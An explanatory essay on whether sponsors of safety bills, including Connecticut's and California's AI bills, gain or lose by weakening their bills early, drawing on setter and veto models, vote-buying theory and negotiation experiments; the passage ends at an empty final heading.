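# Do preemptive concessions win support for safety legislation or just weaken it?

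## What is a preemptive concession, and how would we know if it worked?

Sponsors make a preemptive concession when they weaken their own bill before anyone has promised them a vote, neutrality or support in return. Sponsors of safety laws, which put duties on the makers of hazardous products and technologies, often do this hoping to calm an industry or a doubtful governor. People have long disputed whether it works. In 2010 the columnist E.J. Dionne complained that President Obama kept "offering preemptive concessions". Washington Monthly's *How Not to Negotiate* took up the phrase and cited the tax cuts Obama put into the stimulus bill at the outset, wider oil drilling and a federal pay freeze. Republicans had wanted all of these and, according to the magazine, gave nothing in return.

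A more recent case comes from Connecticut, where State Senator James Maroney brought SB 2 to the Senate floor in May 2025. As first written, the bill would have required companies that build or use AI to check their systems for discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, had helped kill a similar bill in 2024 by threatening a veto, and on the day of the vote he was still "really cautious". That morning Maroney announced that he had turned the discrimination mandates into incentives. By night he had removed them altogether, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. He also exempted health care, and the Senate passed the revised bill 32 to 4. Maroney would not predict whether he had done enough to avoid a veto, but said "It would be my hope," according to the news site CT Mirror. Lamont threatened a veto anyway,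 and House Speaker Matt Ritter never called the bill for a vote (CT Mirror, 2025).

### What counts as one

A concession is preemptive when a sponsor weakens a bill without being promised anything in return. If the sponsor gets a stated return, such as a vote or a public endorsement, the concession is traded. The same edit can be traded with one person and preemptive toward another. Maroney's revisions were part of a late-night deal in the Senate, where four Republicans co-sponsored them and seven of the eleven Republican senators voted yes. But Democrats held 25 of the 36 seats and had passed the 2024 version on a party-line vote, so Maroney didn't need Republican votes. He needed Lamont's support, and the revisions were preemptive toward Lamont because he had promised nothing.

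Dilution weakens a rule for everyone it covers, as the loss of the discrimination duties did. A carve-out weakens a rule by exempting one group while leaving it intact for the others, as the health care exemption did. An exemption is a carve-out whether the sponsor offered it preemptively or traded it for something.

A side payment leaves the bill's duties alone and gives the other party something else of value. CT Mirror (2026) reported that Maroney's next bill, SB 5 of 2026, absorbed parts of two bills that Lamont was backing. One dealt with children's use of social media and chatbots, and the other with a "regulatory sandbox", a program that lets companies test products under lighter rules. SB 5 was also renamed the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act on the day of the House vote, a change of wording that did not affect any company's duties.

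Corrections, which are changes made to improve a bill on its merits, are harder to tell apart from concessions. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, at first required developers to specify their safety tests before training a model. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, changed the deadline to before release. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that backed the bill, explains that testing is iterative and developers may not know in advance which tests they will need. A fair rule of thumb is that a change is a correction if a sponsor certain of winning would still have reason to make it, as Wiener would have here.

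A sponsor's description of an amendment is not enough to establish whether it is a concession. Calvin presented the move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" as a helpful clarification. The Los Angeles Times, in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), described it as a change in the legal standard developers had to meet.

Sponsors can give ground on five things:

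- Strictness, or how much the rule demands. "Reasonable care" asks less of a developer than "reasonable assurance" that a model is safe.
- Scope, or whom and what the rule covers. Wiener's amendments freed anyone who spends less than $10 million on computing to adapt an existing model.
- Enforcement. Wiener dropped a planned new agency and limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk of it.
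- Timing. Connecticut's SB 5 phases in between October 2026 and January 2028, and employers who break its notice rules may get 60 days to put things right until the end of 2027, according to FPF's *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum.
- Override of state law. A federal bill can cancel or bar state rules. (Lawyers call this preemption, which has nothing to do with preemptive concessions.) Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The override in it would reach state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

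### Who can stop a bill

An American bill must pass one or more committees and a floor vote in each of two chambers (Nebraska has only one) before it goes to the governor or president, who signs or vetoes it. Committees are small panels of legislators who can rewrite a bill or let it die, and sponsors make many of their concessions there. For instance, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in its analysis of SB 1047 that the bill's author had committed to work on further amendments, including changes to enforcement and whistleblower protection. The whole chamber takes part in a floor vote, but only if its leaders schedule the bill. Legislators can override a veto, but usually only with a large majority; Congress needs two thirds of each chamber.

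If the bill fails at any of these points, the status quo remains, which is the law already in force. That law usually covers some of the same ground as the bill. Lamont argued that existing anti-discrimination law already covered AI, so in his view little would be lost if SB 2 failed.

The pivotal actor is the person whose agreement decides whether the bill becomes law. In Connecticut that was the governor, who had no vote in either chamber but whose threat kept the bill off the House floor. A concession helps win this person's agreement only if it brings the bill into their acceptance range, the versions they prefer to the status quo.

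Federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict. In a state with strong rules, those rules are part of the status quo, so a weak federal bill that cancels them can leave people there with less protection than if the bill had failed.

### What a concession can buy

A sponsor who makes a preemptive concession may want votes, which are easy to count, but may also want to weaken the opposition. A trade association that stops working against a bill has been neutralized even if it never endorses the text. *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* (Bos, 2025) gives a formal reason to expect concessions to reduce opposition. In its model, two interest groups, one for the bill and one against, put effort into the fight, and whichever puts in more wins. The further the bill departs from the status quo, the more both groups stand to gain or lose. In the model, a more ambitious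 bill is less likely to pass. However, the model does not allow opponents to demand further amendments once the fight has begun, which is what critics of early concessions fear.

Opponents may also keep fighting for reasons that no amendment removes. LegBranch's *Shutdown Roundtable*, a commentary written during a federal budget standoff, pointed out that politicians who receive a concession at the start cannot tell voters they won it. They gain more by demanding something, getting it into the bill, then rejecting the bill and demanding more.

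The last thing a concession might win is a law that survives lawsuits, repeal attempts and changes of government. It can take years to see whether it has, and a bill may win the votes it needs and nothing else. California's AB 2013, introduced in 2024, made AI developers disclose what data they train on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the bill through its versions. After early objections about trade secrets and vague terms, legislators reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of exact figures. More organizations then joined the opposition, and legislators narrowed the bill again, to generative AI, before it became law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published disclosures, but the AI company xAI sued to block the statute as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The changes had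 not satisfied at least one company about trade secrets, one of the opponents' first objections.

### Four questions for every case

1. Who had asked for the change?
2. What did they promise in return?
3. Whose position moved afterwards?
4. What protection remained?

Connecticut's two bills show why all four are necessary. In 2025 Lamont had objected to the general direction of SB 2, and he promised nothing in return for revising it. Seven Republican senators moved to support the revised bill. Lamont was more receptive for a day ("It's constructive, so we're going to take a look at it"), then returned to his veto threat. The Senate's version kept a duty to tell consumers when AI plays a part in important decisions about them, and a ban on spreading fake intimate images. Senator Gary Winfield voted for it but called the missing discrimination section "a glaring hole".

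In 2026 Lamont got the sandbox and the child safety rules he wanted. He and Maroney reached a deal, his office announced that he would sign SB 5, and the House passed it 131 to 17, CT Mirror reported. He signed it on May 27, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026).

The Senate vote that year was again 32 to 4. The four opponents named in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) are the same four Republicans who voted no in 2025. A researcher who looked only at Senate votes would find no difference between the bill that died and the one that became law, because the difference lay with the governor.

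The 2026 law is a mixed result when judged by the protection that remained. Employers must tell applicants and workers when software helps make decisions about them, and they cannot use the software as a defense against a discrimination claim. FPF notes that they do not have to carry out bias audits or risk assessments. Maroney pledged in 2025 to try again for the discrimination duties he had cut, but the assessments at their center did not come back. Cutting the duties may have lowered the starting point for later bargaining, but Lamont's unchanged dislike of them would explain the missing assessments just as well.

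### Why outcomes mislead

The effort with a preemptive concession failed and the one with a trade succeeded, but too much else changed between the two years to attribute the difference to tactics. In 2026, the state's attorney general backed the effort from the first days of the session, child safety had become a priority for the governor, and the new bill mostly avoided the broad duties on business that had stalled the earlier ones. We also can't observe what would have happened in 2026 without the deal.

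Comparing many bills does not solve the problem, because sponsors choose which ones to soften. In a hypothetical set of 200 bills, 100 are likely to pass, and 80 of those would pass as written. The other 100 are unlikely to pass: 20 would pass as written, and 35 would pass if softened. If sponsors soften only the second group, the record shows that 80 percent of unsoftened bills passed and only 35 percent of softened ones did. Softening then appears to hurt a bill's chances, even though it allowed 15 more bills to pass.

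Of the 35 softened bills that became law, 20 would have passed at full strength, so their sponsors gave up protection and gained nothing. Someone who studies only the successes makes the opposite mistake and credits the softening with all 35.

Sponsors could also bias the record the other way, by softening bills mainly when they sense that the governor is close to signing. The direction of the bias depends on when sponsors tend to soften, which outsiders rarely know. Bos shows how strong such effects can be. Earlier studies had found that bills with interest-group sponsors pass more often, and scholars had credited the groups' strength or the quality of their drafting. In his model, these bills pass more often because groups put forward only proposals that are likely to survive. Legislators in the model also ask for modest changes when the opposition is strong, so milder bills tend to face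 stronger opposition.

The complaints about Obama have the same weakness. KUNC (2010) carried a report that his White House had abandoned the public option, a government-run health insurance plan, "without winning any Republican votes for the concession". That is true, but Republican votes are a poor measure of what the concession achieved. The health bill passed the Senate with votes from the Democratic caucus alone, and some of those senators had refused to support a public option. If their votes depended on its removal, the concession made the law possible.

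### What evidence would do better

Dated records of who supported or opposed a bill are better evidence of whether a concession won support than final votes are. *CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) compiles nearly 13 million positions that organizations and individuals took on bills in 17 state legislatures. A researcher can use such records to check whether an industry group moved from "oppose" to "neutral" in the weeks after an amendment. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) describes about 130,000 positions on bills in Congress from 2005 to 2018, though the data have gaps because of how MapLight, a transparency organization, did its research.

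In these records, about two thirds of the lobbying positions in Iowa are neutral, compared with about 2 percent of the positions in Arizona's public testimony. Hall and colleagues suggest that some groups register as neutral while they negotiate over wording, or to hide their real view. A neutral entry may therefore mean that a concession worked or that the group is holding out for another. The dataset's numerical score also counts "support with amendments" as plain support, so it doesn't show which support is conditional, the information a sponsor would most want. The 17 states covered do not include California, New York or Connecticut.

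Comparing a bill's successive versions with its opponents' requests shows whose request the sponsor met and what protection the bill lost as a result. This is slow work, as the history of AB 2013 suggests, but committee analyses and letters make it possible. If an opponent's change of position can also be dated, the comparison can be fairly persuasive evidence that the concession won support. Fortune (2024) reported, for example, that Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 after Wiener adopted several amendments the company had proposed. Even so, this sequence cannot show whether a smaller change would have been enough.

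Only an experiment builds in the missing comparison between the full proposal and the softened one. A researcher randomly assigns negotiators or legislators to receive one or the other, so that on average the two groups differ in nothing else. But experiments are less realistic, because a legislator who answers a survey about a hypothetical bill faces no lobbyist or veto threat and has no second round of bargaining to prepare for.

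## When does a weaker bill get more votes?

Formal models let researchers compare weaker and stronger versions of the same bill, which real bills don't allow. A researcher specifies what each actor wants, then works out which versions would pass and what the sponsor gives up with each cut. The setter model, which Romer and Rosenthal set out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), is one of the most common.

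They studied local spending, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and voters either approve it or fall back on an amount set by law. Only the official can put a budget on the ballot. The official therefore only has to offer a budget that voters like at least as much as the fallback, even if they would prefer a different one.

### One offer and one decision

Safety rules can be placed on a line from 0 (no rule) to 100 (the strictest possible rule). A pivotal actor, such as a governor, prefers the rule at point p, and the status quo is at q. He accepts a bill at x if x is at least as close to p as q is. The sponsor wants the strictest rule she can get.

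Suppose q = 10 and p = 40. The status quo is 30 points too weak for the governor, so he will accept a bill up to 30 points too strict, which means any bill from 10 to 70. If the sponsor cuts her bill from 90 to 70, he will sign it instead of rejecting it. Cutting it further to 50 gives up 20 points of protection and gains nothing, because he would have signed it at 70.

The top of the range is 2p − q, so it depends on both the existing law and the governor's preference. If q were 30 instead of 10, the strictest bill he would sign would drop from 70 to 50. In general, the worse the status quo, the more the proposer can pass, which is Romer and Rosenthal's main result. They saw a possible test in Oregon, where a school district that lost its budget vote got an amount tied to its spending in 1916. If they were right, districts that had spent little in 1916 should have had bigger budgets in the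 1970s, because a no vote would have left them with less money (in many cases, none). By the same logic, if Governor Lamont thought existing law was enough, Maroney had very little room to go beyond it.

McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, applied the model to presidential vetoes, and their version also covers two situations in which conceding is pointless. If the sponsor only wants 60, she can ignore a veto threat from a president whose favorite point is 40, because he prefers 60 to the status quo of 10. If the president's favorite point is 5, he wants less regulation than there already is and will veto any bill above 10, however much the sponsor weakens it.

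### When the sponsor has to guess

Sponsors rarely know p, the governor's favorite point. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 60, and q is still 10. The governor signs a bill x if p is at least halfway from 10 to x. He is certain to sign any bill between 10 and 30, and the chance that he signs a bill of 30 or above is (110 − x)/80. The sponsor gains x − 10 if the bill passes, so her expected gain from a bill of 30 or above is (x − 10)(110 − x)/80.

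| Bill | Chance of passing | Gain if it passes | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| 70 | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 62.5% | 50 | 31.25 |
| 50 | 75% | 40 | 30 |
| 30 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 100% | 10 | 10 |

A sponsor who holds out for 90 does exactly as well on average as one who retreats to 30, but the first usually gets no law, while the second always gets a weak one. The best bill is at 60, and a bill at 50 or 70 does almost as well. Weakening a bill below 30 doesn't improve its chances, because a bill at 30 already always passes. In the table, every point is worth the same to the sponsor. If she mostly cares about having some law, she should concede more.

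If the sponsor knew what the governor would accept, she could offer him the strictest bill that met his terms. Her expected gain would then be about 59, almost double the best she can do by guessing. This is a strong argument for getting the governor to name his terms before she weakens the bill.

The governor has good reason not to say honestly which bills he would accept. McCarty and Poole describe a 1989 model by Steven Matthews in which a president can make speeches about a bill before Congress writes it. On the scale used here, a governor at 30 would accept a bill up to 50, and a governor at 50 would accept one up to 90. But the governor at 50 would much rather have a bill at 50, so he makes the same veto threat as the governor at 30. The sponsor learns that the governor is unfriendly, but not which kind he is. If those are the only two possibilities, she should hold out for 90 only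 if she thinks the governor is more likely to be at 50. McCarty and Poole also cite a reason for presidents to veto bills early in their terms. Early vetoes make legislators think a president is harder to please, and that reputation helps him on every later bill.

A sponsor who can try again may gain more by starting with a stronger bill. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their model to a sequence of elections. In the example, a sponsor could propose a bill at 90 first. If the governor refuses, she learns that his favorite point is below 50 and can return the next year with a bill at 50. Her expected gain over the two years is 40, against 31.25 for the best single offer. This only works if delay does little harm and the governor doesn't expect the second bill. If he does expect it, he has a reason to reject a first bill that he would otherwise have signed.

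### More than one person to satisfy

In Congress, a group of senators can block a bill by filibustering, or prolonging debate to prevent a vote, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. The president can also block a bill with a veto. Krehbiel therefore argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the legislator who matters is the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one whose vote completes a simple majority.

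This makes it easy to concede to the wrong person. Suppose the status quo is still at 10, the president's favorite point is 40, and the senator who would supply the sixtieth vote is at 30. The president will accept up to 70 and the senator only up to 50. A sponsor who comes down from 90 to 70 to please the president still has no law, and she has lowered her starting point for talks with the senator. The bill can pass only if she goes all the way to 50, which the president would accept without any further concession.

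If a president is too hostile to win over, the sponsor can instead seek enough votes to override a veto. This is difficult. By McCarty and Poole's count, Congress overrode only 104 of the 1,448 regular vetoes between 1789 and 1992. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book on Congress from Carter to Clinton, analyzes one attempt. In 1989 the federal minimum wage was $3.35, and the book puts the wage preferred by the legislator who would decide an override at $4.00. By the distance rule, that legislator should have accepted anything up to $4.65. Democrats opened at $4.65, President Bush wanted $4.25, and the Senate settled on $4.55.

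Bush vetoed the $4.55 bill, the House failed to override him, and later that year he signed a law that raised the wage to $4.25. One explanation is that the estimate of p was slightly too high. An error in p moves the top of the range by twice as much, so a deciding legislator at $3.94 instead of $4.00 would have refused $4.55. The other explanation is that the legislators who sustained the veto preferred $4.55 to $3.35 but correctly expected a smaller increase to follow if they said no.

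### After the opening offer

The setter model doesn't allow for that kind of waiting, because the voter gets one offer and then the game ends. Whether a preemptive concession is wise depends heavily on what others can do afterward.

The opposite of a take-it-or-leave-it vote is a process in which anyone can propose an amendment. Romer and Rosenthal use this process as their benchmark, and under it a majority vote normally settles on the middle voter's preferred point. If that point is 40, a bill that starts at 90 and a bill that starts at 50 both end at 40, so the early concession neither helps nor hurts.

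Real bargaining is often somewhere in between, and there the concession can do damage. Suppose the two sides split the difference between the sponsor's opening bill and the governor's favorite point of 40. A sponsor who opens at 90 finishes at 65, and one who opens at 70 finishes at 55. Both bills become law, but the second is ten points weaker. So the same cut, from 90 to 70, saves the bill if the governor can only say yes or no, but needlessly weakens it if he can negotiate. Bos notes that scholars disagree about which is more common. Some think compromise and amendment run through the whole legislative process, while others find that American bills mostly pass or fail without substantial changes.

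A governor can also narrow the range of bills he will accept. McCarty and Poole discuss models in which a president publicly promises to veto any version but his own. Signing another version would then embarrass him, even if he privately prefers it to the status quo. They compare this to President Clinton waving a pen during a speech and threatening to veto any health bill without universal coverage. A sponsor who suspects such a pledge is coming has some reason to act before the governor makes it.

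McCarty and Poole tested the veto model on actual bills from 1961 to 1986, using roll-call votes to estimate the positions of presidents, proposers and bills. They found strong support for the model's basic structure but rejected several of its predictions. They suspected that presidents were influencing which proposals came up, or that Congress was unsure what presidents would accept.

Laboratory evidence suggests leaving some margin at the top of the range. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), Agranov, Ali and colleagues had groups of three divide a sum of money by majority vote. First proposers averaged less than half of the money in games with up to three rounds and a known order of proposers. Theory implies that they can take practically everything in these games, because one of the others can expect nothing if bargaining continues. Voters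 often didn't realize how weak their position was, and in the longer games they cared more about whether the split was fair. Dividing money is simpler than writing a safety law, so a legislator is probably no better at working out what will happen after a "no" vote. Legislators may also reject bills inside their acceptance range for reasons unrelated to the bargaining.

### Keeping the supporters

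In the simplest model, weakening a bill never loses the votes of strict supporters. Someone whose favorite point is 100 still prefers a bill at 50 to a status quo of 10. But they may not work as hard for it. In Bos's model, where groups for and against a bill compete in effort, weakening the bill can reduce the opponents' motivation more than the supporters'. He measures each side's loss by the square of its distance from the policy. Place the opponents at 0, the supporters at 100 and the status quo at 10. With a bill at 90, both sides have 8,000 units at stake. With a bill at 50, the opponents' stake falls by 70 percent, to 2,400, and the supporters' by 30 percent, to 5,600.

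That result depends on losses rising with the square of distance, so that each additional point of strictness hurts opponents more than the last. If losses rose in proportion to distance, both sides' stakes would fall by half and the balance between them would be unchanged. So a sponsor should ask whether an industry mainly fears the harshest provisions or objects to having a rule at all. If it objects to any rule, cutting the harshest provisions won't reduce its opposition much.

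A weaker bill can also leave supporters worse off than the status quo. If a state already has a rule with a strictness of 60, a legislator from there who wants strict rules should vote against a federal bill at 50 that overrides it. Adding an override to win over opponents can therefore lose votes among supporters of strict rules. Other supporters may reject a weak bill because they expect it to become the status quo that later reformers have to beat.

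### Trading across two issues

The pivot theory also misses some of the best deals. As Magazinnik (2020) points out in the lecture course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, it puts everything on one dimension and leaves out parties, interest groups and local spending favors. *Revolving Gridlock* has an example of what the theory leaves out. In 1988 Republican senators filibustered an earlier minimum-wage bill, and their leader, Bob Dole, tied the issue to 25 of President Reagan's judicial nominees still awaiting Senate consideration. Democrats could have offered him progress on judges without lowering the proposed wage.

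Suppose the governor at 40 also wants a program unrelated to the safety rule's strictness, and values it as much as ten points on the line. Adding it to the bill raises the strictest version he will sign from 70 to 80. The sponsor is better off overall if the program's drawbacks for her amount to less than ten points. Lamont's regulatory sandbox and child safety rules may have served this purpose in SB 5.

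Bellani and Fabella (2016), in *Strategic Compromise in Contests with Two-Dimensional Policy Spaces*, model a government whose reform has one part that an interest group likes and another that it opposes. The government does best by proposing less of the opposed part than it wants and more of the part the group likes, because the group then has less reason to fight. They report that 272 California education bills from 2008 to 2013 fit this pattern. Teachers' unions tend to favor wider access to schooling and oppose measures such as teacher evaluations, so the researchers counted words related to each in the bills' first and last drafts. Word counts are a rough measure of a bill's content. Because all 272 bills became law, the data also can't show whether compromise improved a bill's chances of passing.

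### Why a bare majority can be expensive

Dilution gives every legislator the same weaker bill. A sponsor can also win votes one at a time, with a carve-out for a local employer or a side payment. Her best strategy seems to be to buy only the votes she needs, from the legislators who would accept the least in return. Snyder (1991), in *On Buying Legislatures*, found that the largest payments should go to legislators who are slightly opposed, rather than to firm supporters or firm opponents.

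Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, showed that a larger coalition can be cheaper when the other side moves last. Suppose seven legislators have no preference either way, and an opponent will spend up to 60 to save the status quo. If the sponsor has only four votes, the opponent needs to win back just one, so the sponsor must pay each of the four 60. If the sponsor has more votes, the opponent must win back several, so the sponsor can pay each legislator less.

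| Votes secured | Votes the opponent must win back | Price per vote | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 240 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 120 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 105 |

The sponsor has to pay members so that each is equally expensive for the opponent to win back, or the opponent will go after the cheaper ones. Reluctant legislators make the cheapest coalition smaller. If each of the seven starts out opposed by an amount worth about 20, the sponsor also has to overcome that opposition for every vote she adds, and six votes become cheaper than seven. If, in addition, the opponent will spend only 12, a bare majority of four is cheapest.

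In *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, Fehrler and Schneider (2019) tested these cases with students in Zurich, using computers to play the legislators. When first movers faced an opponent with 60 to spend and no reluctant legislators, they made offers to an average of 6.3 of the seven legislators. But people played worse than the theory assumes. With the same opponent and reluctant legislators, first movers could always have won, but they won only 49 percent of the time, and about a third of them made no offers.

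Critics of the model ask why the two sides should take turns. When Fehrler and Schneider had both sides make offers at the same time, buyers still built oversized coalitions, but the theory explained much less of their behavior. Taking turns reasonably describes a bill that has to survive several stages, where defenders of the status quo can attack after each one. But the extra votes have to be where the bill needs them, as Maroney's lopsided Senate win in 2025 showed.

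In the opening example, cutting the bill from 70 to 50 wasted 20 points because nobody could approach the governor afterwards. But by the same reasoning, if industry can offer him favors, a small one could turn him against the bill at 70, which he barely prefers to the status quo. Turning him against the bill at 50 would take a favor worth more than 20 points to him, so some apparent over-conceding may protect a bill from later lobbying.

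### When theory favors conceding first

The case for a preemptive concession is strongest when someone whose agreement the bill needs would clearly reject it as written and can't easily ask for further concessions. A governor facing a finished bill after the session has ended is much like the voter in the setter model. A committee chair in the second month of the session can still ask for more, so a sponsor dealing with one should usually hold the concession until there is something to trade it for.

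The sponsor also needs to know roughly where the range ends, or have a good reason to think she can't find out by asking. The cut has to be deep enough to satisfy the person who is hardest to satisfy, while still leaving her own side better off than under the status quo. If she can offer something on another issue that matters less to her, she should try that before weakening the safety rule. And if she can easily bring the bill back next year, she can start with a stronger version and risk a refusal.

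## Do early concessions win cooperation in negotiation experiments?

Opening with a strong bill may move the final terms closer to what its sponsor wants, but it may also anger the other side enough to end negotiations. Psychologists have measured both effects, mostly by having people haggle over prices. A few have also tested whether the same concession works better early or late.

### What a modest opening costs

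*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports most results as g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations (by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). Negotiators who made the first offer got better terms than those who moved second (g = 0.42), and those who opened ambitiously got better terms than those who opened modestly (g = 1.14). The size of the first offer correlated with the final agreement at r = 0.62, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

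The usual explanation is anchoring, in which a first offer pulls later offers and the final agreement toward it. People who hear a high price adjust down from it but stop too soon, or they think of reasons the item might be worth that much. Anchoring can also hurt whoever makes the first offer. A seller who opens below what the buyer was ready to pay anchors the talks in the buyer's favor, and a sponsor who opens with a weak bill may do the same for industry.

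But ambitious openings also led more talks to end without a deal (g = −0.42) and left the other side less satisfied (g = −0.40). Petrowsky and colleagues give a rough estimate based on these figures that, out of 100 negotiators who open ambitiously, about 75 would get better terms if they reached a deal, and about 60 would face a higher risk of no deal.

The benefits are less certain than they look, because journals tend to publish positive results. Correcting for this reduced the advantage of going first to between −0.13 and 0.32, so it may not exist. The advantage of an ambitious opening fell to 0.32 by one method and 0.56 by another, and only the 0.32 was statistically distinguishable from zero. The harm to satisfaction and the added risk of impasse barely changed, although the impasse figure comes from only seven studies.

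Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two large experiments. In one of them, 1,052 people played a buyer who could pay at most $25 million for a pharmaceutical plant, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher opening prices drew higher counteroffers, but they also made buyers angrier and less hopeful of a deal. The scripted seller never lowered the price, though, so the experiment can't show whether a later concession would have repaired the damage.

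*Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2023) found the same tradeoff in 26 million real negotiations on eBay, where sellers can list an item at a price and invite lower offers. Buyers who offered less tended to pay less if they got the item, but they were more likely to end up without a deal. On average, buyers best balanced price against that risk by offering 80 percent of the asking price, though the figure varied by product and demand, according to Leuphana University's *Study on successful negotiation on the Internet published* (2023).

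Using the same data, Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Counteroffers* that each percentage point off the buyer's offer went with about 0.8 points off the final price. The risk of failure stayed low for offers above about 85 percent of the list price and rose as offers fell below that level, but offers made soon after listing had no such low-risk range. Outside that early period, a buyer who raises an offer from 85 to 95 percent pays about 8 percent of the list price more and reduces the risk of failure only slightly. A sponsor similarly wastes a concession when she weakens a bill that the governor would already have signed.

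The 0.8 figure probably overstates anchoring. It covers only completed sales, and when a seller accepts an offer immediately, the offer is the final price.

### The same concession, early or late

The closest laboratory test of a preemptive concession comes from accounting. An auditor who thinks a company has overstated its income asks for a downward correction, and the company's financial officers usually want a smaller one. In *Effects of the Timing of Auditors' Income-Reducing Adjustment Concessions* (Tan and Trotman, 2010), financial officers negotiated such a correction with a hypothetical auditor.

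An earlier version of the study, *Effects of auditors' concession timing on financial officers' negotiation judgements* (2008), describes the design. The talks ran for four rounds, and the auditor always gave up the same total amount. Some officers received the full amount before the talks began, some after one round, some gradually, and some at the end. The officers made their own offer just before the auditor's final decision.

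The officers offered larger corrections, as the auditor wanted, when the auditor conceded gradually or late than when the auditor conceded early. The size of these offers affected how satisfied the officers were with the outcome, which in turn affected whether they intended to keep working with the auditor. Every officer received the same total concessions, so the early concessions did worse because of their timing. Officers probably treated an early concession as the starting point and felt no need to reciprocate, which fits the theories of anchoring and reciprocity that Tan and Trotman started from.

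The best time to concede may depend on who is conceding. In *Effect of Concession-Timing Strategies in Auditor–Client Negotiations*, Sun, Tan and Zhang (2015) tested experienced auditors and financial managers, each against a hypothetical counterpart. Conceding at the end worked better than conceding at the start for auditors, but the reverse was true for financial managers. Conceding gradually worked well for both. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to norms that lead people to expect different tactics from auditors than from managers.

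A sponsor of a safety bill resembles the auditor, since she asks companies to accept something they would rather avoid. By that analogy, she should hold her concessions back or spread them out. But if norms drive the result, legislators' and lobbyists' expectations of a sponsor also matter, and none of these experiments measured them.

How a negotiator divides up a concession also affects the response. In the seven studies of *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (2021), some negotiators made concessions that shrank each time, such as lowering a price from $1,500 to $1,210, then to $1,180 and $1,170. Their counterparts inferred that they were near their limit and made less ambitious counteroffers. A sponsor who makes her whole concession on the first day can't signal her limit this way. If industry asks for more and she agrees, she may suggest that further concessions will follow.

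Simply waiting is a different tactic, and it doesn't help everyone. Teichmann and colleagues had 213 people play the seller of a $160 bike who gets an offer either ten minutes or two and a half weeks after listing it. Those with the late offer expected to settle for about $7 less and thought the talks less likely to fail. But Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* describes a separate analysis of 5.9 million eBay listings, which found that buyers became less likely to buy the longer the seller delayed. A sponsor near the end of a legislative session is probably more like the seller who got the late offer.

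### Why an offered concession looks smaller

Kwon and Weingart (2004), in *Unilateral concessions from the other party*, also compared immediate, gradual and delayed concessions, first in a written scenario and then in a role-play. They varied whether the other party attributed its concessions to the negotiator's skill or to outside constraints. In the scenario, both timing and people's beliefs about why the other party had conceded affected how much they valued the object and how satisfied they were. The role-play reproduced only some of these findings.

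People may also think less of a concession simply because an opponent offers it, which the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called reactive devaluation. In their best-known experiment, they asked American pedestrians about a plan for both superpowers to make deep cuts to their nuclear arms. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 percent thought it favored the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

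Some of that drop was reasonable, because a Soviet leader was unlikely to propose a plan that hurt his own country. The results of Ross and Stillinger's study of a campus dispute are harder to explain that way. Students at Stanford wanted the university to sell its shares in companies doing business in apartheid South Africa, and the researchers showed them two compromise plans. The students tended to see whichever plan the university was supposedly about to adopt as the smaller concession. If industry reacts the same way, it may tell a sponsor who removes an audit requirement that the audits were never the main problem.

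Presenting a concession as a response to the other side may reduce this effect. Ward, Disston and colleagues (2008), in *Acknowledging the Other Side in Negotiation*, recruited 39 students who supported legalizing marijuana. Each talked for five minutes with an actor posing as an opponent, who then offered a compromise that the student had earlier rated as somewhat attractive. The actor presented it to some students as a new proposal prompted by what they had just said, and to others as a proposal prepared before they met.

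Students who heard that they had prompted the offer were more likely to accept it. They also rated the concession as larger, 4.05 against 3.45 on a seven-point scale, though they found the plan no more attractive. The sample is small, and those students started out slightly more in favor of legalization, though Ward and colleagues adjusted for that difference. Still, the other students were offered something very close to a preemptive concession, a compromise settled before anyone had asked for it.

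Ward and colleagues also describe a 1972 experiment by Alan Benton, Harold Kelley and Barry Liebling that compared two kinds of opponent. One opened with extreme demands and later compromised. The other opened with less extreme demands and refused to move. People who faced the opponent who compromised felt more responsible for the outcome and more satisfied with it. This result is awkward for a sponsor who drafts a moderate bill and then defends every line of it, because her opponents win no concessions from her, even though she may have conceded more in the draft than a tougher colleague would have overall.

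### The case for going first

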